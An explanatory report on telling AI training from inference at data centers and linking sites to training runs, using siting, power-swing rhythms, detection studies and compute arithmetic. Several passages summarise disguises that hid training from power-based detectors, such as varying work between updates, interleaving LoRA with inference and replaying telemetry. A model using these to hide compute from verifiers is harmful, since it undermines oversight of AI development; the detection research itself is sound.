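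Calling these locations "remote" can be misleading. Georgetown's Steers Center describes "rural" data centers as close to power lines, water, permits and willing partners, though perhaps more than an hour from the nearest business district. A hundred kilometers of fiber adds one millisecond to a round trip.

Some sites are much farther out. Fierce Network's *AI's power crunch is forcing data centers into unconventional places* quotes a warning that they can be many hundreds of kilometers from the nearest interconnection hub, where networks exchange traffic. MDC Data Centers, which operates such hubs, says this distance is the main obstacle to reusing old training sites for inference. The distance would add only a few milliseconds of delay. The cost of laying enough fiber could be a bigger problem, especially for a small site, but a gigawatt campus can spread it over far more chips.

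Existing cloud regions, the groups of connected data centers from which cloud companies serve customers, attract inference. A business that keeps its software and databases in one region may want the model there too, because moving data out takes time and often costs money. According to McKinsey, about 70% of new core campuses combine inference with general computing, often in separate buildings or halls. AI chips in an established cloud region are therefore weak evidence of inference. But companies also have reasons to keep inference on training campuses. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes a scenario in which large shared datasets keep training and inference in the same place, and calls the future geography of inference "not yet settled".

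Data-residency rules also affect inference more than training, since inference often handles customers' private data. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) gives the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as an example of a limit on where companies can send requests. In Luo and Yang's model, a site that fails the legal test is excluded, however fast or cheap it is. Training on restricted data can face similar limits. These rules usually determine only the country or bloc, so a company can still build in the countryside.

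Size probably explains much of the apparent link between remoteness and training. Frontier training usually needs a large site, while inference can run at small ones, and it is hard to find a gigawatt of power and a few hundred acres in a city. Large sites therefore tend to be outside cities whether they are used for training or inference, so an observer who knows a site's size learns little more from its location. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) describes a general shift from dispersed data centers near users to concentrated AI clusters, and does not limit that shift to training.

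### An early attempt to sort sites by their chips

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used the type of chip to separate places suited to training from places suited to inference. They listed all 187 regions that six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, offered in October 2023, and recorded which of five Nvidia chip types customers could rent in each. They also interviewed ten experts from cloud companies, research and policy.

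The regions were in 39 countries, of which 30 had GPUs for rent. The researchers treated the A100 (2020) and H100 (2023) as relevant to training, and the older V100 (2017) as better suited to inference. This gave them three groups:

- The "Compute North" consisted of 15 countries with A100s or H100s, in addition to the United States and China, which the researchers discussed separately as the two leading powers.
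- The "Compute South" consisted of 13 countries that had only V100s, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.
- The "Compute Desert" was the rest of the world, with no GPUs for rent from these six companies.

Of the nine regions with H100s, the newest chips, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. China had more regions with GPUs than the United States, 27 to 22, but mostly offered V100s. Export controls help explain why China had older chips, but not why so many other countries did.

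The interviewees gave an explanation similar to the siting rule. Developers elsewhere could send training work to the United States without much loss of performance, so cloud companies had little reason to duplicate their best clusters abroad. They wanted chips closer to the user for uses such as voice assistants. One interviewee expected exceptions in Europe, where some organizations needed to train large models on data that couldn't leave the continent.

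But the researchers didn't observe any workloads. They counted regions without knowing how many chips each one held, because cloud companies treat those numbers as highly confidential. A region with a handful of A100s therefore counted as much as one with thousands. They also left out private clusters and TPUs.

Epoch AI's database now fills some of these gaps for large sites. In WANSpec, Martin and Dogar recorded where Amazon's customers could use a given model, which is a more direct sign of inference.

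The division by chip type no longer identifies workloads well. Abilene's Blackwell chips were already being used for both training and inference in 2025. A site with only V100s is still very unlikely to be training a frontier model, but the newest chips no longer suggest training in particular. The study remains more useful for showing which countries had access to advanced chips in 2023 than for showing how those chips were used.

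### Remote sites with a known purpose

Abilene is the best test of the siting rule because companies have disclosed what happens there. Someone using the rule would have correctly guessed that the site was used for training, since OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there, but would have missed that it also runs inference. The distance to users adds little delay. A signal could travel to Dallas, roughly 300 km away, and back in about 3 milliseconds, and to New York and back in about 25.

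GPT-4 fits the rule less well. If EdgeCore is right about Des Moines, OpenAI trained the model in a medium-sized city with an established data center industry. Google's Goodnight campus will be near a wind farm and Meta's Hyperion will use gas, but neither fact shows whether the site is for training or inference, because both need electricity.

Two or three cases can't establish how often the rule holds, and a larger sample is hard to assemble. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026) had data on where a set of AI data centers were, but not on which ones did training or inference, so it had to simulate different arrangements.

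Suppose, as an invented example, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a large site is mainly for training, then learns that it is remote. If 90% of large training sites and 10% of large inference sites were remote, the estimate should rise to 90%, which is roughly how people use the rule. If the figures were 80% and 60%, the estimate should rise only to 57%. The second pair of figures seems closer to the truth because both workloads compete for power.

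A remote location should raise the estimated probability that a large site is used mainly for training by about five to ten percentage points at most, and by less if the campus is only an hour or two from a big city. A location in an established cloud hub should shift the estimate slightly toward inference. Either workload can run in either location, and a campus like Abilene may be used mainly for training one month but not the next.

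## Other evidence of what the chips are doing

A site's electricity use may be a better clue to its workload than its location is, because a large training run makes power demand rise and fall in a regular rhythm. All the chips calculate at the same time, then use much less power while they pause to combine their results before the next update to the weights. Chips that serve customers handle requests arriving at irregular times, so their combined demand usually has no such rhythm.

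### Power swings in large training runs

Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia recorded this rhythm during a large training job on H100 servers. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) explain that a GPU runs close to its maximum rated power while it calculates and can fall close to idle while it communicates. The swings may repeat about once a second or once every few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. In the recorded trace, most of the energy in the swings was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). They report that demand at a single data center can swing by tens of megawatts in extreme cases.

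*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates the swing in power draw for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Each chip uses 700 watts at full load and about 100 when idle. Power supplies waste about a tenth of the electricity they draw, so a 600-watt drop at the chip reduces the draw from the grid by 667 watts. The whole cluster's draw therefore swings by 66.7 MW, in cycles of one to ten seconds.

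This calculation assumes that every chip goes completely idle at the same moment. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) model the power draw of AI training for grid studies and use a typical drop of about 30%. With that drop, the same cluster's power draw would swing by a little over 20 MW, which is still a large change for a utility to handle every few seconds.

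The operator is best placed to measure the power swings, though its routine records may be too coarse to show them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs in five buildings. Each rack's power supply averages its readings over one second, and Meta logs the result every few seconds, so a swing that repeats once a second largely disappears from the log.

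A utility's ordinary records are coarser still, because utilities compare planned and actual demand over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, as Choukse and colleagues note. However, many grid companies also have phasor measurement units, which measure voltage, current and frequency at important points on the network. In *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, written for the US Department of Energy, Jenkins (2026) writes that these units detect slow oscillations from data centers very well but miss or distort fast ones. The basic rhythm of a training run, around one cycle per second, should be slow enough for them to detect.

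*Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report Jenkins was summarizing, recommends adding instruments that record the full electrical waveform. These instruments capture fast oscillations but produce far more data to send and store.

Outsiders rarely get any of these measurements, and usually learn at most that a grid company noticed an oscillation. Yazdanpanah (2025), a presentation about large loads on the Texas grid, lists oscillations of about 40 MW on July 24, 2024, and about 50 MW on October 25. The slides don't identify the sites or the cause, and large loads in Texas include cryptocurrency mines as well as data centers. The October oscillation was at about 23 hertz, much faster than the cycle of a training run, so that cycle probably didn't cause it. A list presented by the CIGRE US National Committee (2025),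 an association of power engineers, includes one oscillation at a "compute load" in Texas and another at a data center served by the utility Dominion, but doesn't name the user or the workload in either case.

### How operators smooth the swings

Grid companies want the swings removed because they can damage equipment. Vibrations can build up if the swings match the natural frequency of a power plant's turbine or a long transmission line. Choukse and colleagues describe limits that a utility may set on how quickly a site changes its demand and on how much of its fluctuation falls within a critical frequency range, such as 0.1 to 20 hertz.

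Operators can meet such limits in several ways, all of which weaken the evidence of training:

- Software can give the chips useless calculations to do during the pauses. A Microsoft system called Firefly did this while slowing the training job by less than 5%.
- The chips can limit their own swings. Nvidia built controls into the GB200 that set a minimum power level and restrict how quickly power rises.
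- Batteries or other storage can supply power while the chips calculate and recharge during the pauses. With *EasyRider* (2026), a proposed power supply for racks, an 80% drop in a rack's power appears to the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds.

Meta used the first approach at its 150 MW site. Its software could make each GPU draw nearly 800 watts on work whose only purpose was to use power, and it reduced that work when the real job needed the chip. Ardestani and colleagues report that this completely removed the training pulses from the power readings of a site-wide cluster, with less than a 3% effect on performance.

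Regular swings in a data center's power draw are fairly good evidence of training. A flat load is poor evidence of inference, though, because a training cluster's power draw can be smoothed. The largest training clusters are the most likely to have smoothing because they cause the most trouble for the grid.

### Identifying training from power readings

Three studies tested whether software could recognize training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from the chip's built-in sensors. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used a simulated meter for an entire data center.

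| Study | Readings | Data | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Power, memory use and other measures, once a second | Recordings of 15 to 60 seconds | 98.2% accuracy | About 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power of one GPU, 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings, with 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks | 97% accuracy | 48–88% of training detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
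| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site, usually 20 times a second | Simulated five-minute recordings | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% over a day |

The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. Kimpson and colleagues treat the 98.2% as the result without the hardest disguises, while Gargiulo and Kulp describe it as the average across 20 families of disguise, each new to the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari's method also depends on software that the operator controls, so an operator could replay readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one.

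Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids that problem because the operator doesn't control it. Training stands out in their recordings mainly because it updates the model's weights, which inference doesn't do. The speed of an update depends mostly on the speed of the chip's memory, so the processor does less work during the update and power dips briefly.

The disguise that worked best against them alternated short LoRA updates with long stretches of inference. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters instead of all the model's weights. An extra rule that looked for the brief power dip caught nearly all of these recordings. The four disguises tested reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

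This is a good result for a single chip in a laboratory, but getting it requires someone to open the server and attach a probe. A meter on the cable entering a site would be much easier to install. It would also measure thousands of chips at once, along with everything else the site was running.

Kimpson and colleagues designed their method for that kind of meter. The training rhythm drifts because one overheated chip or congested network link can slow every other chip in the run, so a test that looks for a single steady frequency can miss the signal. In the simulations, such a test detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm typically drifted by 0.1 hertz.

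Their method divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame, it measures how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz stands out from the others. It then looks for the best path through the frames, allowing the frequency to change but subtracting a penalty for each change:

Score = (total strength along the path − total penalty for changes) ÷ number of frames

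A training rhythm gets a high score even if it drifts, because the path can follow it. Random fluctuations from inference produce a jagged path with a low score. In one simulated inference recording, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

The meter can be simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, so Meta's routine rack logs would be too coarse for this method.

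Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding a training run. Limiting training to a fifth of the site's AI power didn't help, and neither did raising power during the pauses. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work between updates, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. But it made learning less efficient. In a small test, a 30-million-parameter model trained this way needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, though frontier models might behave differently.

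An observer with a permanent meter can also combine many recordings. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms daily. The researchers therefore used a stricter test that combined evidence from the whole day. It kept the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per run and still caught 87% of the best-disguised runs.

All the site-level results come from simulated power data. Published measurements support much of the training simulation, but the researchers built the inference simulation themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings. They also didn't simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load completely. A second meter between the battery and the chips could still detect the pattern in the chips' power use, but installing one would require access to the site.

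### Daily changes in demand

Hourly power readings may also distinguish training from inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training to a large factory that runs at a fairly constant level for days or months. Inference rises and falls with customers' requests, so a site serving one region should use more power during the day than in the middle of the night.

The operator and the utility can both see this pattern in ordinary meter data. They can also compare a site's highest demand with the maximum its equipment could draw. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers that found a gap of about 3% for training, because all the chips peak together, and about 21% for inference, because servers peak at different times.

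Both patterns become much less clear when a site runs more than one kind of work. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a site where customer requests get first use of the GPUs and less urgent batch jobs fill the rest, using job records from a university supercomputer and request records from Microsoft's cloud. The combination made total demand smoother, but rapid changes remained. A site run this way could serve customers all day and train on spare chips at night, with little difference in hourly power.

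Customers in several time zones can also flatten the daily cycle. Conversely, a training site may have a daily cycle because cooling uses more power on hot afternoons. Meta planned for cooling and other mechanical systems to use about 10% of the power at its 150 MW site and found that demand sometimes exceeded the plan in summer.

Outsiders can't normally get hourly readings for a particular site. A thermal image can show that equipment is hot at one moment, but finding a daily cycle would require many images from different times of day.

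### Backup power, chips and connections

Backup generators are one of the few clues that outsiders can check themselves, using images or air permits. Training can arguably tolerate a power cut better than inference can, because developers regularly save the state of a training run and can restart from the latest copy, while customers notice an inference outage immediately. A site with few generators would therefore be more likely to be for training.

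Backup power equipment is a weak clue to whether a site does training or inference. ESIG's *Large Data Center Load Study Considerations* (2025), a presentation from an association of grid specialists, lists the same electrical equipment for both. It suggests that inference sites may need less reliable power than ordinary cloud data centers. Having few generators may therefore help distinguish an AI site from a cloud site, but it doesn't show which kind of AI work the site does. A developer can also send customers' requests to another site during an outage, while an interrupted training run leaves thousands of expensive chips idle. Batteries are ambiguous too, because they may provide backup power, smooth the site's power demand, or do both.

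Outsiders usually have to guess which type of chip a data center uses, and knowing it would reveal little about whether the site is used for training or inference. Ardestani and colleagues say Meta's GB200 cluster can run either. They planned its power around pretraining because that was the most demanding use, so even a site designed for pretraining may later be used for something else.

Rack density can be misleading for the same reason, and it is hard to observe from outside. Meta put 36 GB200s in each rack, half as many as in a standard Nvidia rack, and linked the racks in pairs. It budgeted about 49 kilowatts per rack. This let Meta install 83,000 advanced GPUs in conventional buildings without a central liquid-cooling system. An observer who expected a frontier training cluster to have the densest racks could have dismissed the site.

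Fast connections between buildings are better evidence that a site was built to train large models. Meta gave each GPU 800 gigabits per second on a network reserved for traffic between GPUs, four times the GPU's share of the general network. The dedicated network used 8% to 9% of the site's power. The operator and its equipment suppliers know about these connections, and outsiders might see trenches for cables during construction. A utility meter wouldn't measure the network's power separately from the chips'. Even a confirmed connection would show only that the buildings could work on the same training run.

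### Where training and inference overlap

Training and inference are hard to tell apart partly because the categories overlap. During reinforcement learning, a model generates large numbers of answers for the scoring system to rate. Generating them is technically inference, although its purpose is training. This work can also run on separate chips from the weight updates, in which case most of the chips may never update any weights.

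A reinforcement learning run that spends most of its time generating answers might look from the outside like the disguised LoRA training that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. Their recordings didn't include reinforcement learning, and Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate it, so their high detection rates may not apply to this increasingly important part of frontier training.

Developers also run finished models for their own research, such as testing them or producing training data for the next model. This uses the same hardware as serving customers. Large batches of tests can have a regular rhythm, which Kimpson and colleagues warn could cause false alarms.

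Company totals give a rough starting point for estimating how common each use is. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. In 2024, a larger share went to R&D, and most of that R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. If R&D compute was divided similarly in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute that year.

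Epoch AI notes in its documentation that Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. Neither company's figure covers 2026, and the shares could have changed considerably. OpenAI, for instance, has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

These shares are also company-wide, so they don't show how each site was used. OpenAI could have used one site almost entirely for training and another almost entirely for serving customers, or split every site evenly between the two. Epoch AI's site records don't show which it did, because they have fields for water use, construction companies and operating costs but none for workload.

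### How much a clue should change an estimate

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an observer starts with even odds that a site's main use is training, and then finds a clue that is twice as likely at a training site as at an inference site. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

New odds = starting odds × how many times more likely the clue is under training

The odds that the site is mainly for training rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which is a probability of 67%. There is still a one-in-three chance that it is mainly for inference.

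The conclusion depends as much on the starting probability as on the clue. For whether a particular group of chips is working on a final training run, a starting probability of 25% may be more reasonable, and the same clue then raises it only to 40%.

A second clue of equal strength would raise the first estimate to 80%, but only if the two clues were independent, and many clues about data centers are not. A large new campus is more likely to be remote, have fast connections between its buildings and have limited backup power, whatever its chips are doing. An observer who counted each of these traits as separate evidence would be much too confident.

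If Kimpson and colleagues' simulated results held at a real site, their test would be far more informative than the clues available to outsiders, such as generators. A positive result would be about 96 times as likely with an undisguised training run as without one, which would raise a 50% probability of training to 99%. The outside clues are probably less than twice as likely at a training site as at an inference site.

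### The training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a useful test because they changed what some of its chips were doing without changing the buildings. On August 18, the company announced that it had begun a two-week pause in reinforcement learning intended for deployment of its latest models. In September, it said it would pause other training for its most capable models, as well as evaluations and inference in which those models used tools.

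Ordinary satellite images would almost certainly not have revealed either pause, because the cooling units and substations stayed where they were. Construction continued at Abilene, so an observer who tracked only the site's capacity would have seen it grow. Counting parked cars wouldn't have helped much either. In March 2026, Epoch AI took the smaller number of cars beside Abilene's third and fourth buildings as a sign that those buildings might still be starting up, but staff have to maintain a data center whether or not its chips are training.

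A thermal image could have shown a pause if OpenAI had left a large block of chips idle. An observer would have needed images of the right site from before and during the pause, but OpenAI's announcement that it trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene doesn't show where the paused work on later models was running.

The chips also probably did not sit idle. The August pause covered only one kind of training, so OpenAI could have used the capacity for other experiments or for customers. The September pause was broader but applied only to the most capable models. Unused chips are expensive, and a developer short of compute would have good reason to use them for something else.

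A utility would have had a better chance of noticing a pause in training. If a large synchronized run had stopped, the regular swings in the site's power use could have disappeared the same day, unless the operator was already smoothing them. Reinforcement learning might have produced only weak swings to begin with. Hourly meter data from July to October could show whether demand at Abilene fell during the announced dates, but a steady load wouldn't prove that OpenAI had kept training, since it could have been using the same chips to answer customers' questions.

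## Linking a site to a particular training run

Even an observer who is sure that a site is training models has to work out which ones. A simple calculation shows whether the site has enough chips for a given run:

Operations = H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second × utilization × seconds

The second term is the peak speed of one H100 on 8-bit numbers. Utilization is the share of that peak that the chips achieve on useful work. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. For a large run, 35% is a reasonable assumption.

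For 100,000 H100e and a run of 90 days:

1. The chips' combined peak is 1.98 × 10²⁰ operations per second.
2. At 35% utilization, they perform 6.9 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second.
3. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so the run comes to about 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

The same formula also gives the number of chips a run of a given size would need. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a threshold in some AI laws, would need about 18,600 H100e for 90 days. The power required depends on the chip, so the figures below use Epoch AI's estimates of IT power per chip.

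| Chip | Number needed | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 18,600 | 27 MW |
| Trainium2 | 28,300 | 25 MW |
| GB200, counted as single GPUs | 7,300 | 15 MW |

A developer willing to wait 180 days could halve these numbers.

All of these clusters would fit easily into a site under 100 MW, the size that observers often miss. A 100 MW site full of GB200s would have about 121,000 H100e and could perform 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Failing to find a large site is therefore poor evidence that a developer hasn't done a run of 10²⁶ operations. It is much better evidence that the developer hasn't done a run of 10²⁸ operations, which would need about 1.86 million H100e for 90 days, more than both Colossus campuses had together in September 2026.

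The result depends on the assumed utilization and run length. If utilization is between 25% and 45% and the run lasts 60 to 150 days, 100,000 H100e could perform between 2.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. The error in the estimate of the site's chips adds to this uncertainty.

The standard assumptions can underestimate a cluster's size by more than half, as they do for Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B. Meta disclosed that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At 35% utilization for 90 days, that would take about 7,000 H100s. Meta used 16,000, partly because it trained mainly with 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 is half as fast as with the 8-bit numbers assumed in the estimate.

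### Why a matching capacity is weak evidence

Suppose an observer estimates that a model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and finds that its developer uses a site with 100,000 H100e. That site could have trained the model, but so could any larger site, in less time or with only some of its chips. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. A run on 100,000 of them would have used about 6% of its compute, and the observer couldn't tell from this calculation which chips were used.

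Large sites can also train several models at once. The blogger alby13 (2026) reports in *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models* that Musk announced on April 8 that Colossus 2 was training seven models. One was an image and video generator, and the other six were versions of Grok, xAI's language model, with 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. If xAI had divided the chips evenly, an observer who assigned the whole site to one model would have overestimated that model's compute sevenfold.

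The observer also needs to estimate the model's training compute, which is hard for closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. In its EU summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, OpenAI gives the amount of text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens". Training on that much text would take at least 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations if Astra uses 200 billion parameters for each token, and at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ if it uses 2 trillion. Musk has given parameter counts for Grok, but the calculation also requires the number of tokens.

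For a closed model of 2026, training compute is often easier to estimate from the hardware. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train Astra. If they were GB200s, they were equivalent to about 253,000 H100s, and a 90-day run at 35% utilization would come to about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. That may be a useful estimate of Astra's training compute, but it can't help identify the site. The chip count came from OpenAI's description of the site, so comparing the estimate with the site's capacity would be circular.

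### What observers said and what developers later confirmed

A fairer test of the method is to compare what outsiders said about a site with what the developer later said. In an early case, Fortune (2024) reported in September that Colossus 1, xAI's Memphis cluster, would train Grok 3. When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, it said it had trained the model on Colossus.

This prediction was correct but not difficult. Musk was promoting both the cluster and the model, and Grok 2 had used only about 15,000 H100s, so the much larger new cluster was obviously meant to train its successor. xAI also kept training and inference unusually separate. LatestLY's *Elon Musk Says xAI’s ‘Colossus 1’ Supercluster With 230K GPUs* reports Musk's statement that the site's GPUs were for training Grok and that cloud providers handled inference. His statement was no longer a reliable guide to the site's use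 once SpaceX began renting its chips to other developers.

Abilene was harder to link to a particular training run. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training "what I think will be the best model in the world" there. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects news about OpenAI's models, added that this was "likely the GPT-6 model". The next month OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and said it had trained the model in Abilene. Altman was probably talking about GPT-5.5, not GPT-6, although OpenAI could have been training more than one model at the time.

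OpenAI later trained a GPT-6 model in Texas. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra was its largest training run, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its "Stargate site in Texas". The site is almost certainly Abilene, since the other Texas sites in the program were still under construction.

What OpenAI did at Abilene for GPT-5.5 is also disputed. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, claims that only the later reinforcement learning used the 100,000-GPU cluster. If so, the pretraining took place on other hardware, perhaps at another site. OpenAI's statement is consistent with this, because reinforcement learning is also training.

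Two other statements make the claim more plausible but don't settle it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Astra as "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. GPT-5.5 therefore used at most 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI had also trained and deployed GPT-5.2 on systems that included both Nvidia's older Hopper chips and GB200s, according to Eassa's *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA*, so it could easily have used different clusters for different stages.

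PC Gamer's article also shows how a reporting error could ruin the feasibility calculation. The headline gives 100,000 GPUs, but the text describes 100,000 server racks. At 72 GPUs per rack, those racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs and need about 15 gigawatts.

The next case, Grok 5, is unresolved. R&D World reported rumors that xAI would train it at Colossus 2 on more than 200,000 GPUs drawing about a gigawatt. These figures don't fit together well, since 200,000 GB200s need only about 420 MW of IT power. CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, writes on its blog that xAI has confirmed the model is in training and that a SpaceX filing links it to Colossus 2. The rumor about the site is probably right, but the account of the filing is secondhand, and xAI could still use other chips before it releases the model.

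An early 2025 note by Lockwood predicted that Project Rainier would be a training cluster with five times the performance of Anthropic's largest existing one. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude". Amazon says that Anthropic uses Rainier to "build and deploy" Claude. These statements confirm that Anthropic uses Rainier and does some training on it, but they don't link a particular version of Claude to a particular campus.

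Meta has linked a model to a cluster without saying where the cluster is. Epoch AI's documentation says that Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and used it for Llama 4. The documentation gives no location, and Epoch AI isn't sure whether two earlier clusters of 24,000 H100s became part of the larger one. An observer with an accurate chip count would still have to find out which building held the cluster.

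Of the predictions in the five cases, one was correct (Grok 3), one was probably wrong (the model at Abilene in March), and three remain unresolved. Five cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and they favor sites that companies like to talk about. Still, nobody in these cases identified a model from a site's capacity alone. In the Grok 3 case, the developer was already publicizing the project, and Altman himself had named the Abilene site.

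Developers have confirmed only three pairs of site and model: Grok 3 at Colossus 1, GPT-5.5 at Abilene, and GPT-6 Astra at the Texas Stargate site. For GPT-5.5, the confirmation may cover only part of the training.

### Training one model at several campuses

The calculation so far assumes that a run takes place at one site. A developer can also put a copy of the model at each of several campuses and give each copy different training data. After every batch, each campus has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight. The campuses have to average their gradients before starting the next batch, or the copies will drift apart.

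For a model with a trillion parameters, a gradient stored at two bytes per parameter is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection of one terabit per second would take 16 seconds to send it. If the chips need ten seconds to process a batch, they could spend more time waiting than calculating. At 16 terabits per second, sending the gradient would take one second. That is a modest amount of bandwidth inside a data center. At Meta's 150 MW site, 20 GPUs have that much in total on the network reserved for GPU traffic. Providing it between cities requires a lot of fiber and expensive equipment.

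Delay is a smaller problem if the campuses only exchange gradients. A round trip between sites 1,000 kilometers apart takes about 10 milliseconds, which is negligible when a batch takes ten seconds. But groups of chips within each campus divide up the calculations for a single copy of the model, and they may have to exchange results hundreds of times per batch. If 400 of those exchanges had to travel between the sites, at an extra 10 milliseconds each, they would add four seconds to the batch. Developers therefore keep this traffic within a building or campus and send only the gradients over long distances.

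Google has already trained a frontier model, Gemini Ultra, this way. It disclosed in its 2023 Gemini technical report that the training run spanned multiple data centers, with the chips synchronizing at every step. Google split each copy of the model across a group of up to 4,096 TPUs, and the groups exchanged gradients. It didn't name the data centers, and no single site hosted the whole run.

Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it was connecting its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta over a dedicated fiber network so that they could work on the same training job. The sites are roughly 1,000 kilometers apart, close enough for the delay to be manageable. The announcement is good evidence that Microsoft wants to train across both sites, but not that any particular model was trained on them. An observer also can't tell from the buildings how much of their capacity a joint run would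 get.

Project Rainier may be another example. *Amazon’s Constellation of Compute* describes a plan to connect data centers in Indiana, Mississippi and elsewhere into an "ultracluster". DataCenterNews reports that Amazon has connected several US sites with very fast networks. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) adds a location in Pennsylvania, citing one unnamed source.

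But Albergotti also reports that most of Rainier's chips do inference, which doesn't require the campuses to exchange gradients. The connections could also be used to move training data or send customers' requests to whichever site has spare chips. Anthropic may have trained one model across several states, but the public evidence shows only that the project was spread across them.

### Exchanging updates less often

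Developers can use much slower connections if the copies of the model synchronize less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy for many steps, perhaps 500, and then sends the others only the total change in its weights. The sites combine the changes and start the next round from the same weights.

In the example above, 500 batches would take about 5,000 seconds. Sending 16 trillion bits over that time needs only 3.2 gigabits per second, which an ordinary commercial connection can provide. The copies drift apart between exchanges, though, so the model may learn less from the same amount of compute. In the original experiments, eight groups of chips matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. But the largest model had only 400 million parameters, so the result may not hold for a frontier model.

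Larger public runs have since shown that the approach works over the internet. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The company reported that the chips spent 83% of the time calculating, compared with 96% when it used only machines in the United States. These figures don't measure any loss in how well the model learned.

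Participants using GPUs they rented or owned trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model released in March 2026, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but only about 0.5% of a 10²⁶-operation run. Publicly known decentralized runs are still far smaller than frontier runs.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because the chips that generate answers need a new copy of the model only occasionally and can be far from the chips that update the weights. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way in 2025. As reinforcement learning takes up more of frontier training, a single run could use many sites even if all the weight updates happen at one.

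A well-funded developer would also have an advantage over these public projects, since it could install thousands of identical chips at each site and buy fast connections between sites. If it lost 17% of its capacity, as INTELLECT-1 did, it would need about 22,400 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Split across ten sites, that is 2,240 chips and 3.3 MW of IT power per site. Many ordinary data centers are larger than that, so satellite images would be of little use for finding these sites.

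*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for checking compliance that would require ruling out both hidden data centers and "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". The paper treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, such as monitoring devices attached to chips and whistleblower programs.

### When the largest site indicates the largest run

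For the very largest runs, a developer's biggest site is still a fair guide to scale, and Astra is the best example. Epoch AI estimated that Abilene's first two buildings had about 255,000 H100e on March 24, 2026, almost exactly the computing power of 100,000 GB200s. Anyone who assumed in March that OpenAI's next big run would fill the site would have got the number of chips about right.

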